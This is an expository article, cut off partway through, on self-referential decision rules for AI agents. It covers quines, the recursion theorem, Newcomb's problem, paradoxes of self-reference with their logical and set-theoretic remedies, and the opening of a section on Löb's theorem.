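# Self-referential decision rules in AI agents and the formal constraints on them

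## What it means for a decision rule to refer to itself

A decision rule is the procedure that takes an agent's information and returns an action. An ordinary decision rule concerns only the world outside the agent. It works out what each option would bring and returns the best. A self-referential decision rule also refers to the agent's own code, output or policy. Such rules come up when the agent is part of the situation it reasons about, for instance because somebody has predicted its choice or another agent runs the same program. Researchers study these rules mostly with tools from mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and take most of their test cases from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational.

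*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are parts of their own environment, explains the difficulty by comparing such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the press with the best result. The embedded agent has no such function, because its environment contains it and the action it will take is a fact about that environment.

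A very small example is an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and that checks, before it takes either, what it is going to do:

```
define choose():
    if choose() returns 10, return 10
    otherwise, return 5
```

These three lines are the agent's decision rule. The rule is self-referential because its second line mentions the rule's own output. The rule leaves open how the program is to find out what choose() returns.

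Logicians use the word "self-reference" broadly. In *Self-reference and Logic*, Bolander (2005) applies it to anything that refers to itself, including sentences, thoughts, pictures and computer programs. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) defines a choice as self-referential when choosing an option affects whether the choice satisfies the norm that guided it. The program choose() fits both definitions because its second line sets a condition that the choice makes true or false.

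### Code, output and policy

A decision rule produces a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. Since choose() observes nothing, its policy has a single entry. If the program could read the colour of a lamp in the room that may be red or green, there would be four possible policies: $5 under both colours, $10 under both, and the two mixed ones.

A rule can refer to the agent's code, as in "if the other program has the same text as this one, take the $5". It can refer to the agent's output on this occasion, as choose() does. It can also refer to the agent's policy, as in "if this program takes the $10 under a red lamp, take the $5 under a green one". The action then depends on what the agent would do in a situation it is not in.

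Programs with different code can have the same policy. For example, adding a comment to a program changes its code but not its policy, so a test for identical code will not match the two versions, even though they act identically.

A program can use its own text as harmlessly as any other data, because the text is complete before the program runs. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives the example of a machine that accepts its own description and rejects every other input, which involves no paradox. But no general method can predict a program's output from its text. Let D be any program that always halts and is supposed to predict, from another program's text and input, whether that program will accept the input. We can then write a program R that runs D on R's own text and input, rejects if D predicts that R will accept, and accepts otherwise. D's prediction about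 R is therefore wrong, and since D could be any such predictor, no predictor is right about every program. So even an agent with a perfect copy of its own code has no method that is guaranteed, in every case, to work out what that code will do.

### How a finite program can hold its own description

That proof assumes that R can get hold of R's text, which looks impossible at first. If a program contains a full copy of itself, the copy must contain a copy, and so on without end. The way out is for the program to contain a recipe for its text. Here is a line of Python that prints exactly itself:

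```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

1. The first command stores a template under the name c. The template is the string between the quotation marks.
2. The expression c % c fills in the template. Where the template has %r, Python inserts a quoted copy of whatever stands after the percent sign, which here is the template again. The doubled %% comes out as a single one.
3. The print command displays the result: "c =", then the template in its quotation marks, then the print command. This is the original line, character for character.

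The program avoids an infinite regress because its template has only a gap where the template's own copy will go. The program uses the same string twice, first as the template and then as the text that fills the gap. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs quines in 1979, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

Once a program has assembled its own text, it can print the text, measure it, compare it with a rival program's, or search for theorems about it. The general result is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s. In Fenner's version, for every program A there is a program R that behaves on any input w as A does on the pair (R, w). A carries out a task using whatever program text it is given, and R carries out the same task using its own text.

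The proof uses the same construction as the quine, with "print" replaced by A. Let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program: "Run M on M's own text and call the result r; then carry out A on r and the input." Given its own text, F outputs a program R: "Run F on F's own text and call the result r; then carry out A on r and the input." Running F on its own text produces the text of R, so r is the text of R, and R carries out A on its own text and the input. As Fenner remarks, R obtains its description in the first part of its computation rather than starting with it.

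Fenner also gives a double form of the theorem, based on a result of the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which two programs each have access to the text of both. An agent needs something like this when its environment is also a program. *Embedded Agency* models the choice between $5 and $10 with two programs, an agent and a universe that outputs whatever the agent outputs, and each refers to the other by quining.

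### Sentences that behave as if they mentioned themselves

An agent that searches for proofs about its own output needs self-reference in sentences as well as in programs. A *formal system* consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is a common example. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or derivable from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is stronger, because a consistent system may still prove falsehoods.

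Arithmetic is about numbers, but logicians can give every sentence a code number, and an arithmetical formula can then express a property of sentences by expressing a property of their numbers. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of Kleene's theorem in this setting. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), it holds for any theory S that extends first-order arithmetic. For every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that S proves

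ψ ↔ φ(⟨ψ⟩)

where ⟨ψ⟩ is the code number of ψ. If φ expresses "is provable", for example, the lemma supplies a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that it is provable. The construction resembles the quine: a formula with a gap receives its own code number as the filling. Strictly speaking ψ does not refer to itself. S merely proves that ψ stands or falls with the claim that ψ has the property, and for mathematical purposes that is as good. The resemblance between the two theorems is no accident either. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), following the mathematician F. William Lawvere, derives fixed-point theorems in logic and in computability theory from the same simple scheme.

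Fenner describes a program that goes through all possible proofs in some formal system and halts if it finds a proof that it will run forever. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and halt, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists, and the program runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does. This is Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem in outline. An agent whose reasoning is sound can therefore be unable to prove a true statement about its own behaviour.

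Self-referential sentences are harder to define than all this suggests. Leitgeb (2002), in *What Is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, finds two definitions inadequate. The first is that a sentence is self-referential if it contains a term that refers to it. By this definition, "P or not P, or this sentence is untrue" is self-referential and "P or not P" is not, although the two are logically equivalent. The second is that a sentence is self-referential if it is a fixed point of some mapping on sentences, but practically every sentence meets this condition.

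The first of these problems also applies to programs. "If choose() returns 10, return 5; otherwise, return 5" prescribes $5 in every case, as does "return 5", although only the first mentions its own output. This seems tolerable for decision rules. Self-reference is a feature of how a rule is written, so two rules can prescribe the same action even if only one of them refers to itself.

### Rules with two possible outputs and rules with none

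Write *a* for the output of choose(). The program requires *a* to be 10 if *a* is 10, and 5 otherwise, which comes to the equation *a* = *a*. Both 5 and 10 satisfy it. Now swap the two bills:

```
define contrary():
    if contrary() returns 10, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If "not-5" means 10 and "not-10" means 5, this is the equation *a* = not-*a*, which neither value satisfies. The same two patterns appear in logic as the truth-teller ("this sentence is true") and the liar ("this sentence is not true"), which Leitgeb writes as similar equations.

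A value x that satisfies such an equation is a fixed point, meaning that x = f(x), where f maps each output the rule might have to the output the rule then prescribes. With two actions, there are only four possible functions f.

| Prescribed if the output is 5 | Prescribed if the output is 10 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 and 10 |
| 10 | 5 | none |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the last two rules specify one output, and they prescribe the same action whatever their own output is. So with two actions, a rule that refers to its own present output has a unique solution only if its prescription doesn't depend on that output. With three actions, the prescription can depend on the output and the solution can still be unique. Suppose there is a $20 bill as well, and the rule prescribes 5 if the output is 5, 5 if it is 10, and 10 if it is 20. The prescription varies with the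 output, but the only fixed point is 5.

If a computer runs choose() and choose() finds out what it returns by calling itself, the first call makes a second, the second makes a third, and no call ever finishes. Fenner sets his students two exercises on this. In the first, a machine does nothing except run itself on its input. Any behaviour would satisfy that description, but the machine that the proof of the recursion theorem builds starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and it never halts. In the second, a machine runs itself and reverses the verdict. It would have to reject if it accepted and accept if it rejected, so it can do neither and also runs forever. An observer who watched only for outputs could not tell the two machines apart.

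In all these examples, the self-reference is in the meaning of the condition that determines a program's output, because the condition refers to that output. Self-reference can also be causal, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two problems serve as the standard tests for decision rules of this kind. Robert Nozick presented the first in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and it is empty if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

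| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are Gaifman's, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Defect | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

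In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 10 each. The dilemma closely resembles Newcomb's problem when the players are psychological twins or two copies of one program, because each player's choice is good evidence about the other's.

Two theories divide over these cases. Both tell the agent to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and they differ about which probabilities to use. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, lightly adapted, with A for an act, Sᵢ for the possible states of the world and U for utility:

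- *Evidential decision theory*: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)
- *Causal decision theory*: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(if A were done, Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

The evidential formula uses the probability of a state given that the agent does A. The causal formula uses the probability that the state would obtain if the agent did A, which differs from the plain probability of the state only where the act influences it.

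If a predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way the agent chooses, then on the evidential formula, with dollars for utility, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. The causal formula treats the forecast as already made and unaffected by the choice. If p is the probability that the predictor forecast one box, then taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent takes both.

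In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal agent defects for the same reason. The evidential agent cooperates if the probability that the other player makes the same choice is above 0.55, a threshold that follows from an inequality of Gaifman's. That probability is 1 when the players are two copies of a deterministic program with the same input.

Both formulas require the agent to evaluate acts that it will not perform, and knowing its own code makes this harder. The conditional probability P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A). If an agent has worked out that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5, and *Embedded Agency* points out that the evidential calculation for the $5 then divides by zero. The causal formula avoids the division, but it needs a probability for what would happen if this program, which returns 10, returned 5. It is logically impossible for a fixed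 program with a fixed input to return a different output, and most accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover logically impossible suppositions.

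## How logic and set theory block paradoxes of self-reference

When a computer runs contrary(), the program whose output would have to differ from itself, the worst outcome is that the program never stops. In a formal system, the same pattern produces a contradiction. Under the principle of *explosion* in classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, including 1 = 0, so one contradictory definition makes the whole system useless for telling true sentences from false ones. Logicians have spent more than a century developing restrictions that prevent this. Each restriction blocks a particular step in the derivation of a paradox, and usually rules out some harmless self-reference too.

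### Three paradoxes, line by line

Early set theory relied on *naive comprehension*, the principle that for any condition, there is a set whose members are exactly the things that meet it. For example, the condition "is a teacup" gives the set of teacups. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", and ∉ means "is not a member of".

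1. There is a set R such that, for every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x. (Naive comprehension)
2. R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R. (Line 1, with R for x)
3. Suppose R ∈ R. Then R ∉ R by line 2, which contradicts the supposition. So R ∉ R.
4. R ∈ R. (Lines 2 and 3)
5. Any sentence whatever. (Lines 3 and 4, explosion)

The argument does not use *excluded middle*, the law that either a sentence or its negation holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* points out that giving up that law therefore does not help. Nothing after line 1 depends on what sets are, either. The same steps prove, by pure logic, that there is no barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. That result troubles nobody because there was no reason to believe in such a barber, whereas naive comprehension was a reason to believe that R exists. Gottlob Frege's foundations of arithmetic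 included a law that implied naive comprehension, and he learned of the paradox from Russell in June 1902, when his second volume was already in press.

The liar paradox requires a truth predicate T, where T⟨A⟩ means that the sentence A is true. Two rules, *capture* (from A, infer T⟨A⟩) and *release* (from T⟨A⟩, infer A), seem to be part of the meaning of "true". By the diagonal lemma, any language with enough arithmetic and a truth predicate has a sentence L that is equivalent to "not T⟨L⟩". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) then derives the paradox as follows.

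1. Either T⟨L⟩ or not T⟨L⟩. (Excluded middle)
2. Suppose T⟨L⟩. Then L, by release, and so not T⟨L⟩, by the definition of L.
3. Suppose not T⟨L⟩. Then L, by the definition of L, and so T⟨L⟩, by capture.
4. In both cases, T⟨L⟩ and not T⟨L⟩.
5. Any sentence whatever. (Line 4, explosion)

Banning sentences that mention themselves would not block every paradox. Suppose Max says "Agnes's claim is true" and Agnes says "Max's claim is not true". Neither claim mentions itself, yet Max's claim is true if and only if it is not true. The same problem arises for two programs if one must return whatever the other returns and the other must return the opposite. Self-reference can also be accidental, as when someone writes "the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on that blackboard without knowing which room they are in. Inspecting the sentence's grammar would not reveal the problem.

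The third paradox is named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let P be any sentence, such as "1 = 0", and let C be a sentence equivalent to "if T⟨C⟩, then P".

1. Suppose T⟨C⟩.
2. C. (Line 1, release)
3. If T⟨C⟩, then P. (Line 2, definition of C)
4. P. (Lines 1 and 3)
5. If T⟨C⟩, then P. (Lines 1 to 4, now without the supposition)
6. C. (Line 5, definition of C)
7. T⟨C⟩. (Line 6, capture)
8. P. (Lines 5 and 7)

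This proof uses no negation, so it depends on neither excluded middle nor explosion. An easily missed step occurs in line 5, where the supposition T⟨C⟩ counts as a single condition even though it was used twice, in lines 2 and 4. Logicians call the rule that permits this *contraction*. Graham Priest has noted that essentially the same argument underlies Löb's theorem, the theorem that a system proving "if P is provable then P" also proves P.

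In *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox*, Weber and Cano-Jorge show that the impossibility of predicting every program belongs to this family too. They use a pattern from the logician Ahmad, which has three parts: a predicate that obeys capture and release, an operator that behaves like negation, and a sentence equivalent to its own negation. In Turing's argument, the predicate is "halts", and the sentence is about a program that halts on its own code if and only if it does not. Logicians' repairs for the liar paradox are therefore candidates, in principle, for repairing programs that predict themselves.

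### Types

Russell blamed the paradoxes on circular definition. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910), he and Alfred North Whitehead stated the *vicious circle principle*: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection". Under this principle, we can define a set only in terms of things that are available before the definition. R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, breaks this rule because its definition ranges over all sets, including R.

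The theory of types turns the principle into grammar. In the simplified version that Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, sets out, type 0 consists of individuals, type 1 of sets of individuals, type 2 of sets of such sets, and so on upwards. The formula x ∈ y is grammatical only if the type of y is exactly one above the type of x. Then "x ∉ x" is neither true nor false of anything, since it is not a formula, and line 1 of Russell's derivation has no condition to work with. (Russell's own mature theory was more complicated, because he also wanted to block paradoxes about propositions.)

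Russell's vicious-circle principle also forbids descriptions that seem harmless. Quine's example was identifying the most typical Yale man by averaging Yale scores, including his own. Kurt Gödel objected more generally that if a thing exists independently of our description, there is nothing wrong with describing it by referring to a collection that contains it. This defence is weaker for an agent's choices, which do not exist until the agent's rule produces them. Gaifman later adapted Russell's idea to such choices.

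Types are also inconvenient. The largest set at each type contains only the objects one type below, so no set contains everything. The number 2, like every other mathematical object, has a separate copy at every type high enough to contain it, which Holmes compares to a hall of mirrors.

### Separation, and why foundation is not the cure

Ernst Zermelo left the grammar alone in 1908 and weakened comprehension. His axiom of *separation* provides, for any set A that we already have and any condition, the set of those members of A that meet the condition. Instead of R, we get for each set A a set R_A, whose members are the members of A that do not belong to themselves. Line 2 of the derivation becomes:

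R_A ∈ R_A if and only if R_A ∈ A and R_A ∉ R_A.

Let R_A be the set of all members of A that are not members of themselves. If R_A were a member of A, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, which is Russell's contradiction. So R_A is not a member of A, and therefore not a member of itself, and no contradiction follows. For example, if A = {∅, {∅}}, neither member of A is a member of itself, so R_A = A, and A is not one of its own members. The argument that produced the paradox now proves that there is no set of all sets, because every set A lacks R_A as a member.

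Separation only forms subsets of existing sets, so Zermelo had to add further axioms to supply those sets. Sets also no longer have complements. For example, there is a set of teacups but no set of everything that is not a teacup, because the two together would make a universal set. In 1925, John von Neumann relaxed these restrictions by readmitting R and the collection of all sets as *proper classes*, which have members but cannot be members of anything.

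Set theorists later added the axiom of *foundation*. It excludes endless descending chains of membership, in which each set has the next as a member, and therefore any set that is a member of itself. Separation alone blocks the paradox, and foundation could not do so, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem. If we add foundation to naive set theory, lines 1 to 5 remain valid, except that R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, now has to contain every set.

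### Stratification

Self-reference in set theory can mean circular membership, where a set belongs to itself, or circular description, where the condition that specifies a set refers to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine's New Foundations*, the standard theory grew out of worries about circular membership and Quine's 1937 alternative out of worries about circular description.

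Quine's theory, New Foundations or NF, has one sort of object and no types. Any set may be a member of any other, or of itself. Levels enter only as a test on the conditions that define sets. A condition passes, and is *stratified*, if we can give a whole number to each of its variables so that

- wherever "x = y" occurs, x and y have the same number;
- wherever "x ∈ y" occurs, the number of y is one more than that of x.

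The condition "x ∉ x" fails because x would need a number one greater than its own, so line 1 of Russell's derivation is not an axiom. The condition "x = x" passes, and since everything is identical with itself, NF has a universal set V, which is a member of itself (V ∈ V). The formula "x ∈ x" may not be used to define a set, but it is meaningful, and V satisfies it.

A level test on descriptions thus permits much more than a level test on objects, but it still excludes some harmless reasoning. Georg Cantor proved that no function f from a set X reaches every subset of X, by considering the set of all x in X with x ∉ f(x). In NF the standard definition of a function requires x and f(x) to have the same level, whereas "x ∉ f(x)" requires f(x) to be one level higher. So the usual proof is unavailable, and for V the theorem is false, since every subset of V is already a member of V. NF also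 contradicts the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once. Ernst Specker proved this in the early 1950s, although all known failures of the axiom in NF involve enormous sets like V.

For decades it was also unclear whether the test was strict enough, because nobody could derive a contradiction in NF or prove that none existed. Ronald Jensen showed in 1969 that the theory is consistent if it also allows memberless objects other than the empty set. This was reassuring because Jensen's variant avoids the familiar paradoxes in the same way as NF, but as Holmes remarks, NF might still have contained some other paradox.

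From 2010 on, Randall Holmes claimed to have a proof that NF itself is consistent, but it was so intricate that specialists hesitated to accept it. According to *The consistency of NF in Lean?*, a discussion from February 2022, Thomas Forster, an authority on NF, thought the proof was probably correct but could not vouch for it. Sky Wilshaw then wrote the argument out in Lean, a system in which a small program mechanically checks every step. Holmes and Wilshaw (2024) describe that verification as complete in *NF is Consistent*.

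Wilshaw (2024) explains in *New Foundations is consistent* that the theorem verified in Lean is about *tangled type theory*, not NF itself. Tangled type theory is a relative of type theory in which a set can have members of any lower type, and the Lean proof constructs a model of it. The consistency of NF then follows from Holmes's older theorem that either theory is consistent if the other is. That theorem has a much shorter proof on paper. The result also assumes standard set theory with the axiom of choice. With those qualifications, the question of NF's consistency is settled, and a set theory can contain V ∈ V without contradiction.

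### A set that contains only itself

Peter Aczel went further in 1988 and replaced foundation by an axiom that positively demands circular sets. We can draw a set as a diagram, with a dot for the set, an arrow from it to a dot for each of its members, and so on. Under Aczel's *anti-foundation axiom*, every diagram of dots and arrows, loops included, depicts sets in exactly one way. A single dot with an arrow back to itself depicts a set Ω whose only member is Ω:

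Ω = {Ω}

Aczel proved that if the standard axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when his axiom replaces foundation. Russell's argument still produces no contradiction, because separation still applies. For example, if A has the members ∅ and Ω, then R_A is {∅}, which is not a member of A.

Aczel's axiom includes the words "in exactly one way" to settle whether sets such as x = {x} and y = {y} are identical. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, but here that tells us only that x and y are identical if and only if x and y are identical. The standard axioms without foundation therefore leave the question open, much as choose() leaves open whether it returns 5 or 10. Aczel's axiom stipulates that x and y are identical. Without foundation, however, we lose a common method of proof. With foundation, we can prove that all sets have some property by showing that a set has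 it whenever its members do. This fails without foundation because Ω's only member is Ω, so the argument shows only that Ω has the property if Ω has it.

Circularity alone is therefore not contradictory. The equation x = {x} has a solution, and under Aczel's axiom only one.

### Tarski's levels of language

Alfred Tarski used the liar paradox to establish a limit on any consistent theory that uses classical logic and includes enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. The theory's language contains no formula T for which the theory proves "T⟨A⟩ if and only if A" for every sentence A of that language. If it did, the theory would prove this equivalence for the liar sentence L, which would lead to a contradiction.

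Tarski avoided the liar paradox by defining truth for each language in another, richer one. The lowest language has no truth predicate. The next contains the first and adds a predicate T₁ for truth in the first, the one after that adds T₂ for truth in the second, and so on. The sentence "this sentence is not true₁" produces no contradiction, because it belongs to the second language and T₁ applies only to sentences of the first. Later logicians often allow the liar sentence but accept capture and release only for sentences without the truth predicate, which removes the steps in lines 2 and 3.

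A strict hierarchy of truth predicates forbids much ordinary talk. Saying that it is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4 requires T₂ for the outer "true" and T₁ for the inner. Saul Kripke found cases where no assignment of levels works. Suppose Jc says "everything Michael says is true", while Michael says "everything Jc says is true". Each claim needs a level above all the other man's claims, which is impossible. Yet the claims need not be paradoxical. If Michael has also said that 2 + 2 = 5, Jc's claim is false, and therefore so is Michael's. A strict hierarchy would also exclude two agents who reason about each other's predictions, because they stand in the same relation as Jc and Michael.

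A hierarchy also has to ban the phrase "true at some level", because it would bring back the liar paradox. Defenders of the hierarchy struggle to explain why we cannot use a phrase we evidently understand.

Levels also block a paradox that contains no obvious circle. Stephen Yablo imagined an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "all the later sentences on this list are untrue". If the first sentence is true, then all the rest are untrue, including the second. But everything after the second is also untrue, which makes the second true, a contradiction. So the first is untrue, and the same argument shows that every other sentence is untrue. But if all the later sentences are untrue, the first is true, which is again a contradiction. Priest argues that the list is indirectly circular, because a fixed point defines it. Leitgeb replies that the two sides are using different notions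 of circularity. The remedy works whoever is right, because each sentence would need a higher level than the next, and a sequence of whole numbers cannot decrease forever.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke's own theory, published in 1975, keeps a single truth predicate that applies to all sentences of its language, but allows some sentences to have no truth value. It assigns values in stages, starting with the predicate "true" undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, we evaluate every sentence, using the values from the previous stage to interpret "true". A negation has a value only if the negated sentence has one. A sentence of the form "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value.

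A language with six sentences is enough to see the construction work.

| Sentence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Snow is white. | true | true | true |
| 2. Sentence 1 is true. | none | true | true |
| 3. Sentence 2 is not true. | none | none | false |
| 4. Sentence 1 is true or sentence 5 is true. | none | true | true |
| 5. Sentence 5 is not true. | none | none | none |
| 6. Sentence 6 is true. | none | none | none |

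Only sentence 1 gets a value at stage 1, since it alone does not depend on "true". At stage 2, sentences 2 and 4 get values based on sentence 1, and sentence 4 becomes true even though it mentions the liar. Sentence 3 depends on sentence 2, so it gets its value at stage 3. A fourth stage would change nothing, so the values have reached a fixed point. Richer languages need infinitely many stages, but the process always settles because a sentence's value never changes once assigned.

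The liar (sentence 5) and the truth-teller (sentence 6) end up without a value for different reasons. Whether we start by counting the truth-teller as true or as false, it keeps that value at every later stage. If we start by counting the liar as true, it comes out false at the next stage. The truth-teller therefore has a value in some fixed points, while the liar never does. As Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues explain in *Notes to Liar Paradox*, Kripke called a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in the smallest fixed point, which we reach by starting from nothing. The values of grounded sentences ultimately depend on sentences like "snow is white".

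Capture and release now hold as rules for every sentence, but the theory gives up excluded middle, line 1 of the liar derivation. This also weakens the conditional. In Kripke's logic, "if A, then A" is equivalent to "not A or A", so it is not true when A is the liar. The language therefore cannot state the connection between A and T⟨A⟩ as a general conditional. The law that no sentence is both true and not true also has no truth value, because the liar is one of its instances.

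Requiring grounding also excludes some harmless sentences, such as "this sentence is true or this sentence is not true". Assuming it is false makes it true, and assuming it is true leaves it true, so true is the only value it can consistently have. But if we start with no truth values assigned, it never gets one. The same happens with programs. The rule that prescribes $5 whether or not it returns 10 has only one possible output, but it runs forever if it calls itself to check whether it returns 10. The grounding requirement therefore excludes some self-referential rules that have a unique solution, along with those that have two or none.

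Čulina's *How to Conquer the Liar* argues instead for the *largest intrinsic fixed point*, which assigns as many truth values as possible without contradicting any other fixed point. At this fixed point, the sentence just described is true, but the truth-teller still has no value.

### The strengthened liar

The standard objection to Kripke is that his theory cannot express its own diagnosis of the liar, "this sentence is not true." By his account, the liar has no truth value, so it is not true. But to conclude this is to assert the liar itself, which we must then apparently accept as true. Kripke's language escapes contradiction only because nobody can make this assertion in it, as "the liar is not true" has no truth value there either.

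The program contrary() illustrates the difficulty. An observer who knows that it runs forever can infer that it does not return 10, and so by its own rule should return 10. If the program itself could detect that it never returns 10, it would then return 10, making the finding false.

Philosophers have replied in several ways, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on the liar:

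- Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames in effect accept the limitation. On their view, the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the truth predicate has no duty to express.
- Others "close off" the construction by counting everything without a value as not true, and so return to classical logic. This is also Čulina's second step. Capture and release then hold only for sentences that are true or have a true negation. "The liar is not true" becomes assertible, but so does the liar, and we have to assert a sentence while denying that it is true.
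- Hartry Field adds the notion of being *determinately* true, so that we can say that the liar is not determinately true. Since a new liar, "this sentence is not determinately true", appears at once, he provides an infinite series of ever stronger determinacy operators.
- For contextualists such as Tyler Burge, "true" shifts its range in the course of the argument. The liar fails to be true in the narrow sense in which we first understood it, and is true in a wider sense that we adopt when we reflect on that failure.

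Each of these replies has a drawback. Field and Burge both end up with an infinite sequence of notions much like Tarski's, though their versions allow far more self-application within each level. The closed-off theory keeps classical logic but gives up a platitude about assertion. The first reply leaves some facts out of the language, so they have to be stated in a richer one, which was Tarski's original point.

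### Revision and weaker logics

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave up the search for a fixed point in the theory they set out in 1993. They treat "true" as having a circular definition, which provides a rule for improving guesses about which sentences are true. We start with any guess, evaluate every sentence on that basis, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. "Snow is white" soon comes out true whatever the first guess was. The truth-teller keeps the value we first gave it, and the liar alternates between true and false forever. "This sentence is true or this sentence is not true" comes out true from every starting point. The theory forbids no sentence and keeps classical logic at each stage. But capture and release hold only from one stage to the next, so there is no final list of truths.

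Other logicians keep capture and release and change the logic more radically. Priest accepts line 4 of the liar derivation, that the liar is both true and not true. He rejects line 5 because his logic drops explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything. His approach allows every self-referential sentence, but some ordinary inferences fail. From "A or B" and "not A" we can no longer conclude B, since A might be both true and false. Curry's paradox also remains, because its derivation doesn't use explosion.

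One can block Curry's paradox by dropping contraction, so that a premise used twice must be available twice. Line 5 of the derivation then gives only "if T⟨C⟩, then if T⟨C⟩, then P", and the proof cannot continue. The same restriction can block the liar, where lines 2 and 3 each use their supposition twice. But Weber and Cano-Jorge admit that it is hard to see why contraction should fail. Dropping it also means giving up the law "if A, and if A then B, then B", which seems as plausible as any in logic.

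### Four types of remedy

These proposals fall into four types, and each can be tried on a decision rule that mentions its own output.

*Assigning levels* is the method Russell and Tarski used, and Quine used a milder form of it. Applied to agents, it would let a rule mention only the outputs of lower-level rules. This would rule out both choose() and contrary(), and would prevent any two agents from each taking account of the other's choice.

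*Requiring grounding* means accepting an expression that looks circular only if its value can be traced back to something outside the circle. The axiom of foundation imposes this requirement on sets, and some theories of truth keep classical logic but restrict capture and release to grounded sentences. Under this requirement, a decision rule could mention its own output if other facts settled that output first. This excludes choose(), contrary() and the rule that consults itself and then returns 5 whatever the result.

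*Allowing missing values* is Kripke's original method. It permits all three rules but gives none of them an output. Other rules can still refer to them safely. For example, "return 10 if the lamp is red or choose() returns 10" returns 10 when the lamp is red, as long as the program checks both conditions in parallel rather than waiting for choose() to finish. But an agent facing two bills has to do something, so the method needs a default action for when a rule has no value.

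*Weakening the logic* keeps the rules but limits what can be inferred from them. In Priest's logic we could say that contrary() both returns 10 and does not. That may be acceptable as a description of a sentence, but it doesn't help a program decide which one bill to hand over. Dropping contraction is more promising for an agent that reasons about itself, because it blocks using a single assumption twice, here the assumption that the agent will act in a certain way.

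## Provability, Löb's theorem and rules with exactly one output

The remedies for the liar paradox restrict the use of the word "true" or weaken the logic around it. Another approach keeps classical logic and allows every self-referential sentence, but replaces "true" with "provable in this formal system". Sentences about their own provability do not produce the paradox, and many of them have exactly one solution. Similarly, a decision rule that depends on its own output may have no consistent output or several, but it has exactly one if it depends instead on what a formal system can prove about that output.

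The central result is Löb's theorem. According to *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), researchers on AI agents often cite the theorem because it shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### What the provability operator licenses

Take Peano arithmetic, or PA, as the formal system. The formula □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number is the code of a proof of P in PA". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 1 = 0, then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. The logician Martin Löb identified three conditions that this operator satisfies:

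- *Necessitation*: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- *Distribution*: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *Introspection*: PA proves □A → □□A.

This list omits three tempting inferences that fail in general. PA does not prove every instance of □P → P, even though everything it proves is true. When P is ⊥, the formula is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA does not prove every instance of P → □P either, because necessitation applies only to sentences that PA has proved, not to suppositions. ¬□P also does not imply □¬P, because PA leaves some sentences undecided.

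*Provability logic*, or GL after Gödel and Löb, collects the general laws of □. Its axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, distribution, and Löb's axiom:

□(□A → A) → □A

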